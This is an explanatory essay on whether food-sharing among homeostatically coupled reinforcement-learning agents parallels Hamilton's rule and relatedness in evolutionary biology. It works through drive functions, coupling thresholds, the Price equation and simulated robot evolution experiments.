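# Coupling strength and relatedness: when helping among homeostatic agents is evolutionarily stable

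## Homeostatic coupling, Hamilton's rule and evolutionary stability

A homeostatic agent is a program or robot that acts to keep some internal quantity, usually a store of energy, close to a fixed value. In homeostatic coupling, the designer multiplies a second agent's shortfall by a number, the coupling weight, and adds the result to the first agent's measure of its own condition. The first agent may then feed the second, because doing so improves that measure. Relatedness, an older number from evolutionary biology, appears to play a similar role. Biologists use it to discount the good an animal does to its kin when they work out whether a tendency to help will spread.

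Coupling strength resembles relatedness, so what biologists know about when helping lasts and when it collapses might also apply to coupled agents. Anyone comparing the two has to draw on separate literatures. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained coupled agents to share food without referring to Hamilton's rule, the biological principle in which relatedness appears, while the biologists who work with that rule write about genes and offspring.

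### Set points and drives

The formal account of a homeostatic agent comes from neuroscience. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, treat each variable that an animal regulates, such as glucose or body temperature, as one axis of a space. The animal's internal state is a point in that space and the set point, the ideal state, is another. The drive D is a measure of the distance between them:

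D = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

Here hᵢ is the current value of the i-th variable, h*ᵢ is its set point, and n and m are free exponents that control how steeply need grows with distance from the set point. Reward is the drop in drive that an outcome causes, calculated as D before the outcome minus D after it.

In an invented example, energy is the only variable, its set point is 10, and both exponents are 1, so the drive equals the gap between the agent's energy and the set point. A meal worth 3 units takes an agent from 6 to 9, which lowers its drive from 4 to 1 and gives a reward of 3. The same meal takes an agent at 9 past the set point to 12, which raises its drive from 1 to 2 and gives a reward of −1. The value of food therefore depends on the agent's state. If the drive grows with the square of the gap, as it does in one of Yoshida and Man's environments, the meal gives a reward of 15 to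 the agent at 6 but only 9 to an agent at 7, so greater need also makes help more valuable.

The agent learns by reinforcement, using trial and error to find and repeat whatever brings it more reward over time. Keramati and Gutkin prove that for such an agent, maximizing reward is equivalent to staying near the set point, provided that it discounts later rewards relative to earlier ones. Without discounting, every rise in drive cancels against a later fall, so the total reward depends only on where the agent starts and ends. An agent could then nearly starve halfway through without reducing its total reward, as long as it recovered before the end.

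### Coupling, and how it differs from watching

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, put a second agent into this picture. One agent, the possessor, has access to food. The other, the partner, does not. In the coupled condition the possessor's drive is

D = D_self + w·D_partner

where w is the coupling weight, which they set to 0.5. Reward is still the fall in D. At w = 0.5, a fall of 4 in the partner's drive therefore pays the possessor as much as a fall of 2 in its own.

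A rule of choice follows by subtraction. Suppose that passing the food lowers the partner's drive by b, and leaves the possessor's own drive higher by c than eating would have. Over a single step, passing beats eating when wb > c, with b and c both in units of drive. (The inequality is a rearrangement of the formula, and Yoshida and Man do not write it down. Their agents also look further ahead than one step.)

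Coupling the possessor's reward to the partner's energy is different from letting the possessor observe that energy. If a designer lets the possessor observe the partner's energy alongside its own energy and position, but leaves w at zero, the possessor has the information to predict that the partner is about to starve but gets no reward for preventing it. Yoshida and Man call this condition cognitive empathy and the coupled one affective empathy. They trained agents with neither, with each alone, and with both, and only the coupled agents shared food reliably. With coupling alone, the possessor's reward depends on a quantity it cannot observe, so it can learn that feeding the partner tends to raise its reward but cannot tell when the partner is hungry.

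Coupling may not be necessary for helping. An uncoupled agent might well pass the food if it expected its partner to return it. In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) rebuilt the same contrast in a smaller, hand-written controller and limits the finding to that controller. Access to the partner's state had no effect there because w = 0 removed the only path from the partner's condition to the agent's score, but richer systems may have other paths.

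Sanyal also distinguishes coupling from a bonus for the partner's welfare. The planner in that controller scores only the agent's own predicted internal state, and the partner's shortfall enters earlier, as a disturbance to that state. This distinction describes the architecture accurately, and it lets Sanyal remove that one channel and show that helping disappears. It matters less for describing what the agent will choose. In Yoshida and Man's version, the fall in D is the fall in the agent's own drive plus w times the fall in the partner's, which is algebraically the same as a bonus of weight w for the partner's relief. A comparison with relatedness therefore depends on the weight, regardless of where it enters the controller.

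### Hamilton's rule

Biologists measure benefit and cost in fitness, the number of offspring that an organism can expect to leave. An animal that gives up offspring so that another can have more looks like a loser under natural selection, and yet such behaviour is common. W. D. Hamilton's answer was that relatives tend to carry copies of the same genes. A gene that makes its bearer help can gain more copies through the relative than it loses through the bearer, and it spreads when

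rb > c

where c is the fitness that the helper loses, b is the fitness that the recipient gains, and r is the relatedness between them.

For full siblings, r is 1/2. If an animal gives up one offspring (c = 1) and its sibling raises three more as a result (b = 3), the three count as one and a half, because the sibling has an even chance of carrying the helping gene by descent from the same parent. This is more than the one offspring lost, so the gene spreads. For full cousins, r is 1/8, so the same three offspring count as three eighths and the gene declines. Hamilton (1964) wrote in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. II* that the relative must gain more than 1/r units of fitness for every unit the altruist loses. The gain must therefore be more than two units for a sibling and more than eight for a cousin.

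Kinship is the most common source of r, but not the only one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the example of a gene that makes animals help and also makes them prefer a particular feeding ground. Its carriers would meet there more often than by chance, so their help would tend to reach other carriers even if they weren't kin. The rule requires the helper's heritable type to predict the recipient's type better than chance, and r measures how much better. Frank (2009), in *Evolutionary Foundations of Cooperation and Group Cohesion*, describes r as an exchange rate that puts the cost to one party and the benefit to others on a common scale.

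The animal does not need to know any of this. A bird that feeds whatever is in its nest will mostly feed its own young, which is enough for the rule to hold on average. Cuckoos can exploit this behavior by laying their eggs in other birds' nests.

### Rare selfish variants

A trait that can spread when rare may not last once it is common. To determine whether it lasts, biologists ask whether it is evolutionarily stable. Frank supposes that nearly everyone in a population behaves in some way, then checks whether any individual could do better by deviating. The trait is stable if every rare alternative does worse.

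The main threat to a population of helpers is a deviant that accepts help and gives none. Among coupled agents, a selfish variant differs from the others only in having a lower or zero coupling weight. The numbers from the sibling example can illustrate the threat, in a simple calculation that comes from none of these works. Suppose everyone lives in pairs and helps their partner, so that each gains 3 and loses 1, for a net gain of 2. Now add one individual that never helps. If partners are unrelated, it meets a helper, gains 3, loses nothing, and leaves more offspring than anyone else, so helping is unstable. If partners are full siblings, then half the time the deviant's sibling has inherited the same refusal to help. The deviant's average gain is then 1.5, which is less than 2, and it dies out. In this example, the deviant is driven out when, again, rb > c.

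The condition for altruism to spread when rare matches the condition for it to persist once common if benefits and costs add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a game in which they don't. Two altruists get 11 offspring each, and two selfish individuals get 5 each. In a mixed pair, the selfish one gets 20 and the altruist gets none. With random pairing, the selfish type does better at every frequency. Now suppose each individual has a one-half chance of being paired with its own type for certain and otherwise meets a partner at random. A lone altruist among the selfish averages 5.5 against their 5, and a lone selfish individual among altruists averages 12.5 against their 11. Each type can therefore invade the other, so neither is stable. The chance of being paired with one's own type for certain must exceed about 0.45 for altruism to spread when rare and 0.6 for it to persist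 once common (again calculated from the encyclopedia's payoffs, not given in the entry). The thresholds differ because helping is worth less when both parties do it. If the gains and losses added, two altruists would get 15 each instead of 11.

### Altruism as motive and as effect

So far, "altruist" has meant an organism whose behaviour leaves it with fewer offspring. The everyday meaning is different, and the difference is hard to ignore when agents are coupled.

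West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, define altruism by its effects alone. An act is altruistic if it lowers the number of offspring that the actor produces over its lifetime and raises the recipient's. They distinguish these effects from the mechanism that produces the act, using an example from the ethologist Niko Tinbergen. Black-headed gulls remove eggshells from their nests, and this behaviour has two true explanations, neither of which can replace the other. The birds respond to objects that are light, frilly-edged and white or egg-coloured, and predators have more trouble finding a brood without shells around it.

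Altruism as a motive belongs with the first kind of explanation. In the minimal sense that suits a machine, an agent has this motive if it acts to lower another's need. A sterile ant worker shows the fitness effect without the motive. It leaves no offspring and spends its life raising the queen's, which is extremely altruistic by West and colleagues' definition. A fixed response to some cue from the larvae would be enough to produce this behaviour, even if nothing in the ant registered their hunger as a need.

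An example of the reverse is a bird species in which larger groups survive better. West and colleagues note that selection can then favour rearing chicks that are not one's own, because more chicks make a larger group. If the helper's mechanism is coupling, the chicks' hunger raises its own drive, and it feeds them to bring that drive down. Its motive is directed at the chicks, but it still ends up with more surviving offspring than it would have had without helping, so West and colleagues would class the behaviour as mutual benefit. They treat repaid favours the same way, however generous each favour looks at the time.

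Because the coupled agent acts to lower its own drive, one can question whether its motive is altruistic. Sanyal avoids both that word and "empathy" and claims only a fact about control architecture, which seems sensible. The objection has limited force in Yoshida and Man's basic experiments, because the simulation supplies the partner's true state and only the partner's recovery can lower the term w·D_partner. In their later experiments, the agent had to infer the partner's state from outward expressions. Such an agent could in principle lower its drive by avoiding the sight of a hungry partner, so the objection is stronger there. "Motive" here means the quantity that the agent acts to reduce, with no claim about feeling.

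A disposition of this kind can evolve like any other inherited trait, but a theory of why costly helping evolves does not automatically explain it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Morality and Evolutionary Biology* points out. Dridi and Akçay (2016), in *Learning to cooperate*, model what an individual finds rewarding separately from what helps it reproduce. Pairs of individuals repeatedly choose whether to cooperate. Each individual inherits four numbers that set how rewarding it finds each of the four possible outcomes, and it learns from those rewards. A separate set of material payoffs determines how many offspring it leaves. An individual can therefore find mutual cooperation rewarding even when exploiting its partner would have brought a higher material payoff, and selection acts on the inherited numbers through the behaviour they produce.

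### The question

An agent with coupling weight w helps at a given moment if wb > c, where b and c are measured in drive. Hamilton's rule, rb > c, replaces w with relatedness and measures b and c in fitness. It determines whether a heritable tendency becomes more or less common over generations. Hamilton came close to joining the two ideas. In what he called an unrigorous summary, he wrote that social behaviour evolves so that an individual "will seem to value his neighbours' fitness against his own" according to their relationship. The word "seem" matters because Hamilton was describing how evolved behaviour looks from outside, and did not need the animal to have a weight in its head. A coupled agent does have such a weight, which a designer set at 0.5 or any other value without considering who the partner was.

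So the shared form alone does not guarantee that helping is evolutionarily stable. A high w makes an agent generous, but this generosity might spread, vanish or make no difference, depending on how relief from hunger affects the number of offspring or copies and on who receives that relief.

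## When a coupled agent chooses to help

Under the one-step rule wb > c, a coupled agent passes its food when w exceeds the threshold c/b. Here c is the fall in drive that the agent forgoes by not eating, and b is the fall in its partner's drive.

Hamilton's rule sets the same kind of threshold for r, but its b and c are effects on reproduction, averaged over all the occasions when carriers of a helping trait help. This gives one ratio c/b for that trait in that population. A coupled agent's b and c depend on how hungry it and its partner are at that moment, so they change whenever either one eats.

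### The same weight, different choices

In two of Yoshida and Man's environments, the drive is the square of the gap between an agent's energy and its set point, and a meal restores 0.1 units of energy. Call the gap the deficit, d. A meal of size f then lowers the drive by

d² − (d − f)² = f(2d − f)

A partner with a deficit of 0.8 has a drive of 0.64, and a meal takes it to 0.49, a fall of 0.15. A helper with a deficit of 0.3 could have lowered its own drive from 0.09 to 0.04, so it forgoes 0.05. The threshold is 0.05/0.15, and the helper passes if w is greater than 1/3. If the deficits are the other way round, the helper forgoes 0.15 to give its partner 0.05, and w must exceed 3. An agent with a weight of 0.5 would therefore pass the food in the first case and eat it in the second. (This example and the thresholds below are calculations from the formula, not results that Yoshida and Man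 report.)

When both agents have equal deficits, the threshold for w is 1. An agent with w = 0.5 passes food only if its own deficit is less than 0.025 plus half its partner's deficit, so the partner must be much needier. At w = 1, the agent feeds whichever of the two is hungrier. A weight above 1 can make an agent feed a partner that is better off than itself.

An agent with a deficit below 0.05 loses nothing by helping, because eating would overshoot the set point and raise its drive. Any positive weight is therefore enough to make it feed a hungry partner.

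This sensitivity to need comes from the curve of the drive function, not from w. If drive were equal to the deficit, a meal would be worth 0.1 to either agent as long as neither overshot. The threshold would then be 1 at every level of hunger, and an agent with w = 0.5 would let its partner starve rather than give up a meal it could use itself. Keramati and Gutkin choose exponents that make drive rise more and more steeply with the deficit, because animals work harder for food when deprived of it.

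### Training agents at a weight of 0.5

Yoshida and Man modelled their simplest environment on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At each step, the possessor of the food chooses to eat it or pass it to its partner, and whichever agent gets the food becomes High. A High agent that gets no food drops to Low with probability 0.1. The partner can only receive food.

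The drive here is the negative logarithm of how desirable a state is, 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low. Moving from Low to High therefore lowers the drive by about 2.94, and removing a one-in-ten risk of dropping to Low is worth a tenth of that. These numbers give a one-step threshold for each combination of states (again a calculation from the published settings):

| Possessor | Partner | b | c | Passes if w exceeds |
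|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | 2.94 | 0.29 | 0.1 |
| High | High | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Low | Low | 2.94 | 2.94 | 1 |
| Low | High | 0.29 | 2.94 | 10 |

Under the rule with w = 0.5, the possessor passes food only when it is High and its partner is Low. Yoshida and Man ran four conditions 20 times each: none (neither observation nor coupling), cognitive (observation alone), affective (coupling alone) and full (both). Possessors in the none and cognitive conditions rarely passed food, and episodes stayed short. In the affective and full conditions, both agents stayed alive for long stretches of each episode, which could last up to 2,000 steps.

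The full agents passed food selectively, when their partner was Low, while the affective agents passed it often and kept their partner oversupplied. The one-step rule roughly predicts this. For a High possessor with w = 0.5, passing is worthwhile once the chance that the partner is Low exceeds 1/9 (about 0.11). That chance is 0.1 after the partner has gone one step without food and 0.19 after two, so a possessor that cannot see its partner should feed it about every third step.

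The uncoupled possessor's failure to help was predictable in this environment, because passing always exposes it to a risk that eating would remove, and the partner has no way to repay it. Yoshida and Man point out that eating is always optimal for this possessor, whatever the probability of dropping to Low.

The other two environments require more work from the helper. In the grid, the possessor collects food at one end of a row of five positions and must carry it to the other end, where the partner is trapped. Each agent loses 0.003 units of energy per step. A round trip takes about ten steps and delivers enough energy for 33 steps, so the possessor has time to feed both agents. Here too, only the coupled possessors did. In a variant where the possessor had to infer the partner's state from outward expressions, pairs in the cognitive condition lasted roughly 300 to 370 steps, while coupled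 pairs with a trained decoder lasted more than 2,100 on average. A partner that starts at its set point and never eats would reach the fatal limit after 333 steps, so observation alone seems not to have helped the partner.

In the two-dimensional field, both agents can move, eat, carry food and pass it on. An agent whose energy falls below −0.7 cannot move, and accidents occasionally drop a healthy agent to that level. At the field's rate of energy loss, an injured agent has about 300 steps before it dies, and only its partner can bring it food. Yoshida and Man show a coupled agent fetching food for an immobile partner, which can then move again. This is a fairer test of the uncoupled agents, since either might need a rescuer later, but they still did not learn to help in 20 million steps of training. However, both agents used the same network weights, so no coupled agent ever met an uncoupled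 one.

In 2024, Yoshida and Man had reported the same pattern across the three environments, with a larger meal of 0.3 in the field. In both papers, every coupled agent had a weight of 0.5. The experiments therefore compare coupling with no coupling, but do not show how helping changes as the weight rises.

An episode ended if either agent failed, which in the food-sharing task meant spending ten consecutive steps in the Low state. This gave an agent with more reward to collect a reason to keep its partner alive that did not depend on coupling. The same rule applied in all four conditions, and the uncoupled agents did not help, so this incentive was not enough by itself. It may still have added to the effect of coupling. Agents earn reward when their drive falls, so a well-fed uncoupled agent loses little when the episode ends, whereas a coupled agent with a hungry partner could lose a large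 reward. Yoshida and Man did not run a version in which the possessor's episode continued after the partner's death.

### Changing the weight

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) does vary the weight, though its agents have no energy to regulate. They play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent weights its own expected payoff and its partner's, and w is the weight on its partner's payoff divided by the weight on its own.

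The same choice rule applies, with payoffs in place of drive. If the partner cooperates, cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 2 and raises the partner's by 3, so the agent cooperates only if w exceeds 2/3. If the partner defects, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4, so w need only exceed 1/4. In the simulations, two agents with equal weights cooperated with each other in about 20 percent of rounds at w = 0.43, 53 percent at w = 0.67 and 83 percent at w = 1. The rise is gradual because the agents choose with some randomness.

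The threshold is lower against defectors because a defecting partner gains more from the agent's cooperation, and the agent gives up less to provide it. The rule wb > c doesn't depend on whether the partner would cooperate in return. When Albarracin and colleagues paired an agent at w = 1.5 with one at w = 0, the first kept cooperating while the second defected, and the first earned about 5 points less per round.

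Pairs of agents at w = 0 that could infer each other's tendencies from past moves never settled into cooperation, while pairs at w = 1.5 with the same ability cooperated in 95 percent of rounds. This agrees with Yoshida and Man's result for agents that could observe without being coupled.

Planning ahead can lower the weight an agent needs in order to cooperate. Albarracin and colleagues paired agents at w = 0.43 with a partner that copied the agent's previous move. The agents cooperated 47 percent of the time when they considered only the current round and 95 percent of the time when they planned two rounds ahead. The longer plan included the partner's cooperation in the next round, so the agents also expected to benefit directly from cooperating now.

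*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes a possible exception to the need for coupling. The paper cites the homeostatic experiments as support for its account of care, but it also describes an agent that gives up some of its own freedom of action to make a "pet" more mobile, even though it has no explicit objective concerning the pet. The agent does this when the designer includes the pet's states in the agent's representation. If the agent's objective rewards variety in everything it represents, the pet's mobility counts toward the agent's score, so this is arguably another form of coupling.

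### Cutting the channel

Sanyal's experiments, published in April 2026, lack the hidden incentive in Yoshida and Man's environments, because a partner's death does not end the agent's episode. The partner is also passive, so it cannot return a favour.

In the one-step task, the possessor starts with an energy of 0.55 and the partner with 0.20. In the exact solution, the possessor switches from eating to passing at a weight of about 0.91. Without coupling, the possessor eats and ends at 0.79, while the partner ends at 0.19. At the tested weight of 0.95, the possessor passes and ends at 0.54, while the partner ends at 0.44. The total is 0.98 either way, so the possessor gives up the 0.25 that the partner gains.

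The controller scores an action on several internal quantities, including distress (the weighted shortfall in energy), valence (a stand-in for how good or bad the state is) and arousal, so 0.91 should not be read as the ratio c/b. Sanyal breaks down the score at a coupling of 0.95. Distress and valence still favour eating, by 0.031 and 0.100, but arousal favours passing by 0.208, which outweighs them. Arousal favours passing by 0.150 even without coupling, perhaps because eating changes the agent's energy more than the controller predicted. If distress alone decided, this agent would still eat at 0.95.

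The second task is a corridor with food at the left end, the partner at the right end and a hazard between them. The uncoupled agent fetches food, eats it and idles. The coupled agent carries the food across and passes it to the partner at step 9 of 18. Helping lowers its final energy from 0.745 to 0.605 and raises the partner's from 0.02 to 0.27. Sanyal calls this a rescue, meaning that the transfer lifted the partner above its starting energy, though not back to its set point. A weight of 0.25 was enough to produce helping in the corridor when energy demands were low, so the figure of 0.91 applies only to one task in one starting state.

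Sanyal then tested three interventions on the coupling channel. A sham intervention, which left the channel working, preserved helping in both tasks. Cutting the channel or feeding it a false value for the partner's energy eliminated helping. The false-value test is more informative than cutting the channel because it shows that the agent responds to the signal's information about the partner, and that an extra input alone does not produce helping. In the one-step task, cutting the channel gives exactly the same scores as setting the weight to zero, so it mainly confirms that the program works as described.

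This is a single-author preprint about a hand-written controller. The tasks are deterministic, and all 64 nominal random seeds produced identical behaviour. The repeated runs therefore rule out hidden randomness in the program, but they aren't 64 independent pieces of evidence that coupling produces helping.

### Coupling or a reward for the partner's welfare

Cutting the channel removed helping but left the planner intact. Sanyal cites this result against the possible objection that coupling is just a reward for the partner's welfare.

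This evidence is weak, since a designer could delete a welfare bonus just as cleanly and helping would disappear then too. A better reason to separate the two is that Sanyal's controller does not give the partner's distress a fixed weight. The distress passes through predicted energy, valence and arousal, and some of these steps have upper and lower limits. A bonus with a constant multiplier, added at the end, would probably not reproduce the agent's choices in every state, though a more elaborate bonus could. Yoshida and Man's plain sum does not differ from a constant-multiplier bonus in this way.

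An observer who could see only the agents' behaviour would struggle to infer w as well as to make this distinction. If a helper with a deficit of 0.3 feeds a partner with a deficit of 0.8, w is above 1/3 if the drive is squared, but above 1 if it is linear. Even after varying both deficits and noting where the agent switches, the observer would still have to assume a shape for the drive to calculate w. The partner would also have to be unable to reward the helper later, since otherwise the helper might be acting for that reward rather than because of coupling.

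Refusals are even harder to interpret. An agent with a deficit of 0.8 that keeps its food from a partner with a deficit of 0.3 might have a weight of zero, or of 2. Its weight might even be negative, so that the partner's loss counts as a gain. Albarracin and colleagues tested negative weights in the Prisoner's Dilemma and found mutual defection in every round, compared with 99.9 percent of rounds for indifferent agents. Telling spite from indifference would take a different test, such as offering the agent a chance to harm its partner at a small loss to itself.

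## How coupling differs from relatedness and from having a stake

A designer can look up an agent's coupling weight in its code. Relatedness depends on who meets whom across the whole population, so comparing two agents' programs would not reveal it.

### Relatedness as a regression

Give every individual a number p for its heritable type. In the simplest case, p is 1 for an individual that carries a gene for helping and 0 for one that doesn't. Let q be the same number for its partner. Relatedness is the slope of the straight line that best predicts q from p across the population:

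r = Cov(p, q) / Var(p)

The covariance, Cov(p, q), measures how far the two numbers rise and fall together, and the variance, Var(p), measures how much p varies.

With only two types, carriers and non-carriers of a gene, the slope r is the proportion of carriers who have a carrier for a partner minus the proportion of non-carriers who do. Suppose half of a population carries the gene. If three quarters of carriers and one quarter of non-carriers have a carrier for a partner, r is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. If both proportions were one half, r would be zero, even though half of the carriers would still have a carrier for a partner.

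If everyone carries the gene, Var(p) is zero and r is undefined. In Yoshida and Man's field experiment, both agents ran on the same network weights, so their relatedness would become measurable only once a variant joined the population.

### From the Price equation to Hamilton's rule

Hamilton's rule follows from this definition in a few lines. The starting point is an equation that George Price published in 1970. Write F for an individual's fitness (biologists usually write w, which here stands for the coupling weight) and F̄ for the population average. If offspring inherit their parent's type unchanged, then over one generation

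F̄·Δp̄ = Cov(F, p)

where Δp̄ is the change in the average of p, which is the frequency of the gene. This is bookkeeping: a type becomes more common if individuals that have it leave more offspring than those that don't.

The next step splits fitness into parts. Birch and Okasha (2015), in *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, follow the biologist David Queller and fit a straight-line model to the population:

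F = F₀ − c·p + b·q + e

F₀ is the baseline fitness. The cost c is how much lower an individual's fitness is if it carries the gene, with its partner's type held fixed. The benefit b is how much higher its fitness is if its partner carries the gene, with its own type held fixed. The error e is the difference between the individual's actual fitness and the fitness predicted by the line.

Now put this expression for F into Price's equation. The baseline drops out because a constant does not vary with p. The error drops out because the standard way of fitting a line, least squares, leaves errors that are uncorrelated with p. What remains is

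F̄·Δp̄ = −c·Var(p) + b·Cov(p, q) = (rb − c)·Var(p)

The last step uses only the definition of r. Since Var(p) is positive whenever both types are present, the gene spreads exactly when rb > c.

In the invented population above, suppose the baseline is 1 offspring, b is 3 and c is 1. Carriers then average 1 − 1 + 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 offspring, and non-carriers average 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.75. The difference of 0.5 equals rb − c, and carriers rise from 50 to about 56 percent of the population in one generation.

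In this derivation, b is the help that an individual receives. Hamilton instead counted the help that an individual gives, multiplied by r. Birch and Okasha describe these as two views of one process, because relatedness means both that carriers receive more help and that recipients pass on copies of the helper's genes. The two methods usually give the same prediction about what will evolve.

### Weight without relatedness, and relatedness without weight

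The derivation does not involve motives. Frank writes an inequality of the form rb > c twice, with r as the correlation between partners' behaviour in one case and the actor's regard for the recipient in the other, and warns that the identical form is misleading. This regard is close to a coupling weight, although Frank does not discuss homeostatic agents. He adds that biology has a theory, based on genetic similarity, of how much regard an actor should have, but that no theory outside biology determines the amount.

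A designer can set w without regard to r, so the two can differ. If we keep b at 3 and c at 1, and pretend for now that a unit of drive is worth one offspring to every agent, then an agent helps when w is above 1/3, and helping spreads when r is above 1/3.

An agent with w = 0.5 in a population with r = 0 helps and is selected against. Its help reaches carriers and non-carriers equally often, so both types gain the same amount from it. But only carriers lose offspring by helping, so they average one fewer than non-carriers.

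With w = 0 and r = 0.5, helping would be advantageous, but the agents do not help. A variant with a weight of 0.5 would leave half an offspring more than the others, but relatedness does not affect behavior until that variant arises. In a similar case, Yoshida and Man's uncoupled field agents did not learn to help, even though each was partnered with an exact copy of itself.

When the coupling weight and relatedness are both 0.5, agents help and helping lasts. The match may be a coincidence, since choosing a weight of 0.5 doesn't make relatedness 0.5, though selection might link the two over time if weights are inherited. When both are zero, no agent helps, and a variant that did would decline.

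All of this assumes that the weight is heritable. If a designer sets w = 0.5 in every new agent, generous agents can persist indefinitely at r = 0, because their losses don't affect what the next agents are like.

### Evolving robots at different levels of relatedness

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the role of r directly, using simulated robots. Groups of eight small wheeled robots pushed food items towards a white wall. For each item it delivered, a robot either kept the reward or gave it up, in which case the other seven split a reward. Each robot's 33 genes set the strengths of the 33 connections in the neural network that controlled its wheels and this choice.

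Each population had 200 groups. Robots with higher scores were more likely to pass on their genes, with some mutation and a little mixing between genomes. Waibel and colleagues set relatedness, r, by cloning. Groups of eight clones had an r of 1, groups of seven clones and one stranger had an r of about 0.75, and random groups had an r of 0. They set c/b by changing the rewards. They evolved 20 separate populations for 500 generations under each combination of five r values and five c/b values.

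The robots began with random genes and at first shared about half their food. Sharing rose to a high level when r was greater than c/b and fell to a low level when r was smaller. When r equaled c/b, average sharing stayed near one half but individual populations drifted far apart, as expected if selection favors neither sharing nor keeping.

Waibel and colleagues scored each robot on the food it kept and the food it received from others, with no credit for the success of its clones. They call this score inclusive fitness, but it did not include relatedness, which affected the outcome only through who was in the group.

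These robots had no coupling weight. They couldn't tell clones from strangers, had no memory of past encounters, and did not represent anyone's hunger. Selection still produced helping when r was high, by favouring whatever connections made an output neuron trigger sharing. A second simulation study, *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, found the same contrast at the extremes of r. Robots that always worked with a clone evolved to help at high rates, while robots with random partners evolved to help less often than they would have by accident.

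The result is strong evidence that Hamilton's rule can hold even when mutations have large effects and genes interact. Textbook derivations often assume that each mutation has a small effect and that genes act independently. Waibel and colleagues found that, in the two treatments they checked, over 40 percent of mutations changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter, and that the effect of a mutation depended on another gene in nearly 60 percent of cases. But they still assumed that a shared item was worth the same to a recipient whether or not that recipient also shared, which made costs and benefits additive.

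### Is the rule general?

Biologists disagree about whether Hamilton's rule holds when costs and benefits aren't additive. Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson wrote in 2010 that the rule "almost never holds". In response, 137 researchers signed a rebuttal, and defenders have since argued that the rule needs no restrictive assumptions.

Birch and Okasha think both camps are right, because each camp means something different by b and c. The critics treat b and c as fixed payoffs in a particular model, such as the offspring gained from one act of help, so for them the rule is exact only if payoffs add. If b and c are instead the slopes in the regression above, as the defenders intend, the rule is true of any population, because its derivation doesn't assume that a straight line describes fitness well. Birch and Okasha say most theorists use a third, approximate version, which applies when selection is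 weak.

The game from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which helping is worth less when both parties do it, illustrates the disagreement. (The calculations here are new.) With a selfish partner, an altruist has 5 fewer offspring than a selfish individual would. A selfish individual gains 15 offspring from having an altruistic partner. Two altruists get 11 each, 4 fewer than if these effects added, so the interaction is −4. With b = 15 and c = 5, the classic rule predicts that altruism spreads if r is above 1/3, but a rare altruist actually needs an r above about 0.45.

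The regression version correctly predicts whether altruism spreads or declines, but its b and c change with the frequency of altruists, even though the payoffs of the game stay the same. At r = 0.5, when altruists are rare, the slopes are b ≈ 13.7 and c ≈ 6.3, so rb exceeds c and altruism spreads. When altruists are nearly universal, b ≈ 12.3 and c ≈ 7.7, so rb is less than c and altruism declines.

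van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, argues that the solution is to use a different rule for each kind of interaction. He starts by generalizing the Price equation so that it works with curved models of fitness and with interactions, as well as with straight lines. Each model yields its own rule. The simplest covers traits that affect only their carrier, and the classic Hamilton's rule is the next one up, the simplest of the rules for social traits. Adding an interaction between the partners' types gives a rule that Queller proposed in 1985:

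r·b + r₁₁·b₁₁ > c

Here b₁₁ is the extra gain or loss when both partners carry the gene, and r₁₁ = r + (1 − r)p̄, which for simple carriers and non-carriers is the chance that a carrier's partner is also a carrier. For the encyclopedia's game, the rule becomes 15r − 4r₁₁ > 5. This requires r > 0.45 when p̄ is near 0 and r > 0.6 when p̄ is near 1, matching the thresholds derived directly from the payoffs. At r = 0.5, under the rule, altruism spreads until a quarter of the population is altruistic. The payoffs stay fixed, and the rule depends on the state of the population only through r and r₁₁.

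van Veelen's main argument concerns what generality is worth. Suppose a biologist leaves the partner out of the regression altogether and predicts fitness from p alone. The resulting rule is that a trait spreads if its carriers have more offspring, and it is also true of every population. Nobody uses it to explain altruism, because it lumps the help that carriers receive together with what they pay. So the fact that a rule always gets the direction right cannot be a reason to prefer it. By the same reasoning, van Veelen argues, biologists should not use the classic rule when partners' types interact.

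Birch and Okasha argued a decade earlier that the regression form shows what otherwise unrelated models have in common. A principle can explain by unifying even if it predicts little, and they concede that the predictions are limited here. In some simple models, an intervention that raises r also raises the regression version of c/b, so that cooperation becomes less likely. Regression slopes also don't always measure causal effects, and nobody has a general account of when they do.

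This defence seems reasonable for comparing theories, but less helpful for predicting the effect of putting more clones in each group. Van Veelen's version is better for that because its payoffs stay the same when the population changes, though it can't make forecasts on its own. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation* (Allen, 2025), a commentary sympathetic to van Veelen, points out that his method, like the older regression, needs the outcome of selection as an input.

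Coupled agents will probably need the interaction term. Suppose an agent has a deficit of 0.3, its drive is the square of its deficit, and each meal reduces the deficit by 0.1. A meal from its partner lowers its drive by 0.05 if it has given its own meal away, but by only 0.03 if it has already eaten its own meal. Help is therefore worth more to a helper than to a selfish agent, at least in units of drive.

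### Converting drive into fitness

Whether that difference carries over to reproduction depends on how many offspring a unit of drive corresponds to. The four cases above assumed a fixed rate of one offspring per unit of drive for everyone, which is unrealistic.

Let kₕ be the fitness that the helper gains from one unit of relief, and kₚ the fitness that its partner gains from one unit. With b and c in drive, Hamilton's rule becomes

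r·kₚ·b > kₕ·c

A coupled agent that helps when wb > c will follow this rule only if w = r·kₚ/kₕ. Setting w equal to r is correct only when a unit of relief is worth the same to both. (This is a rearrangement of the two rules, and no one cited here writes it down.)

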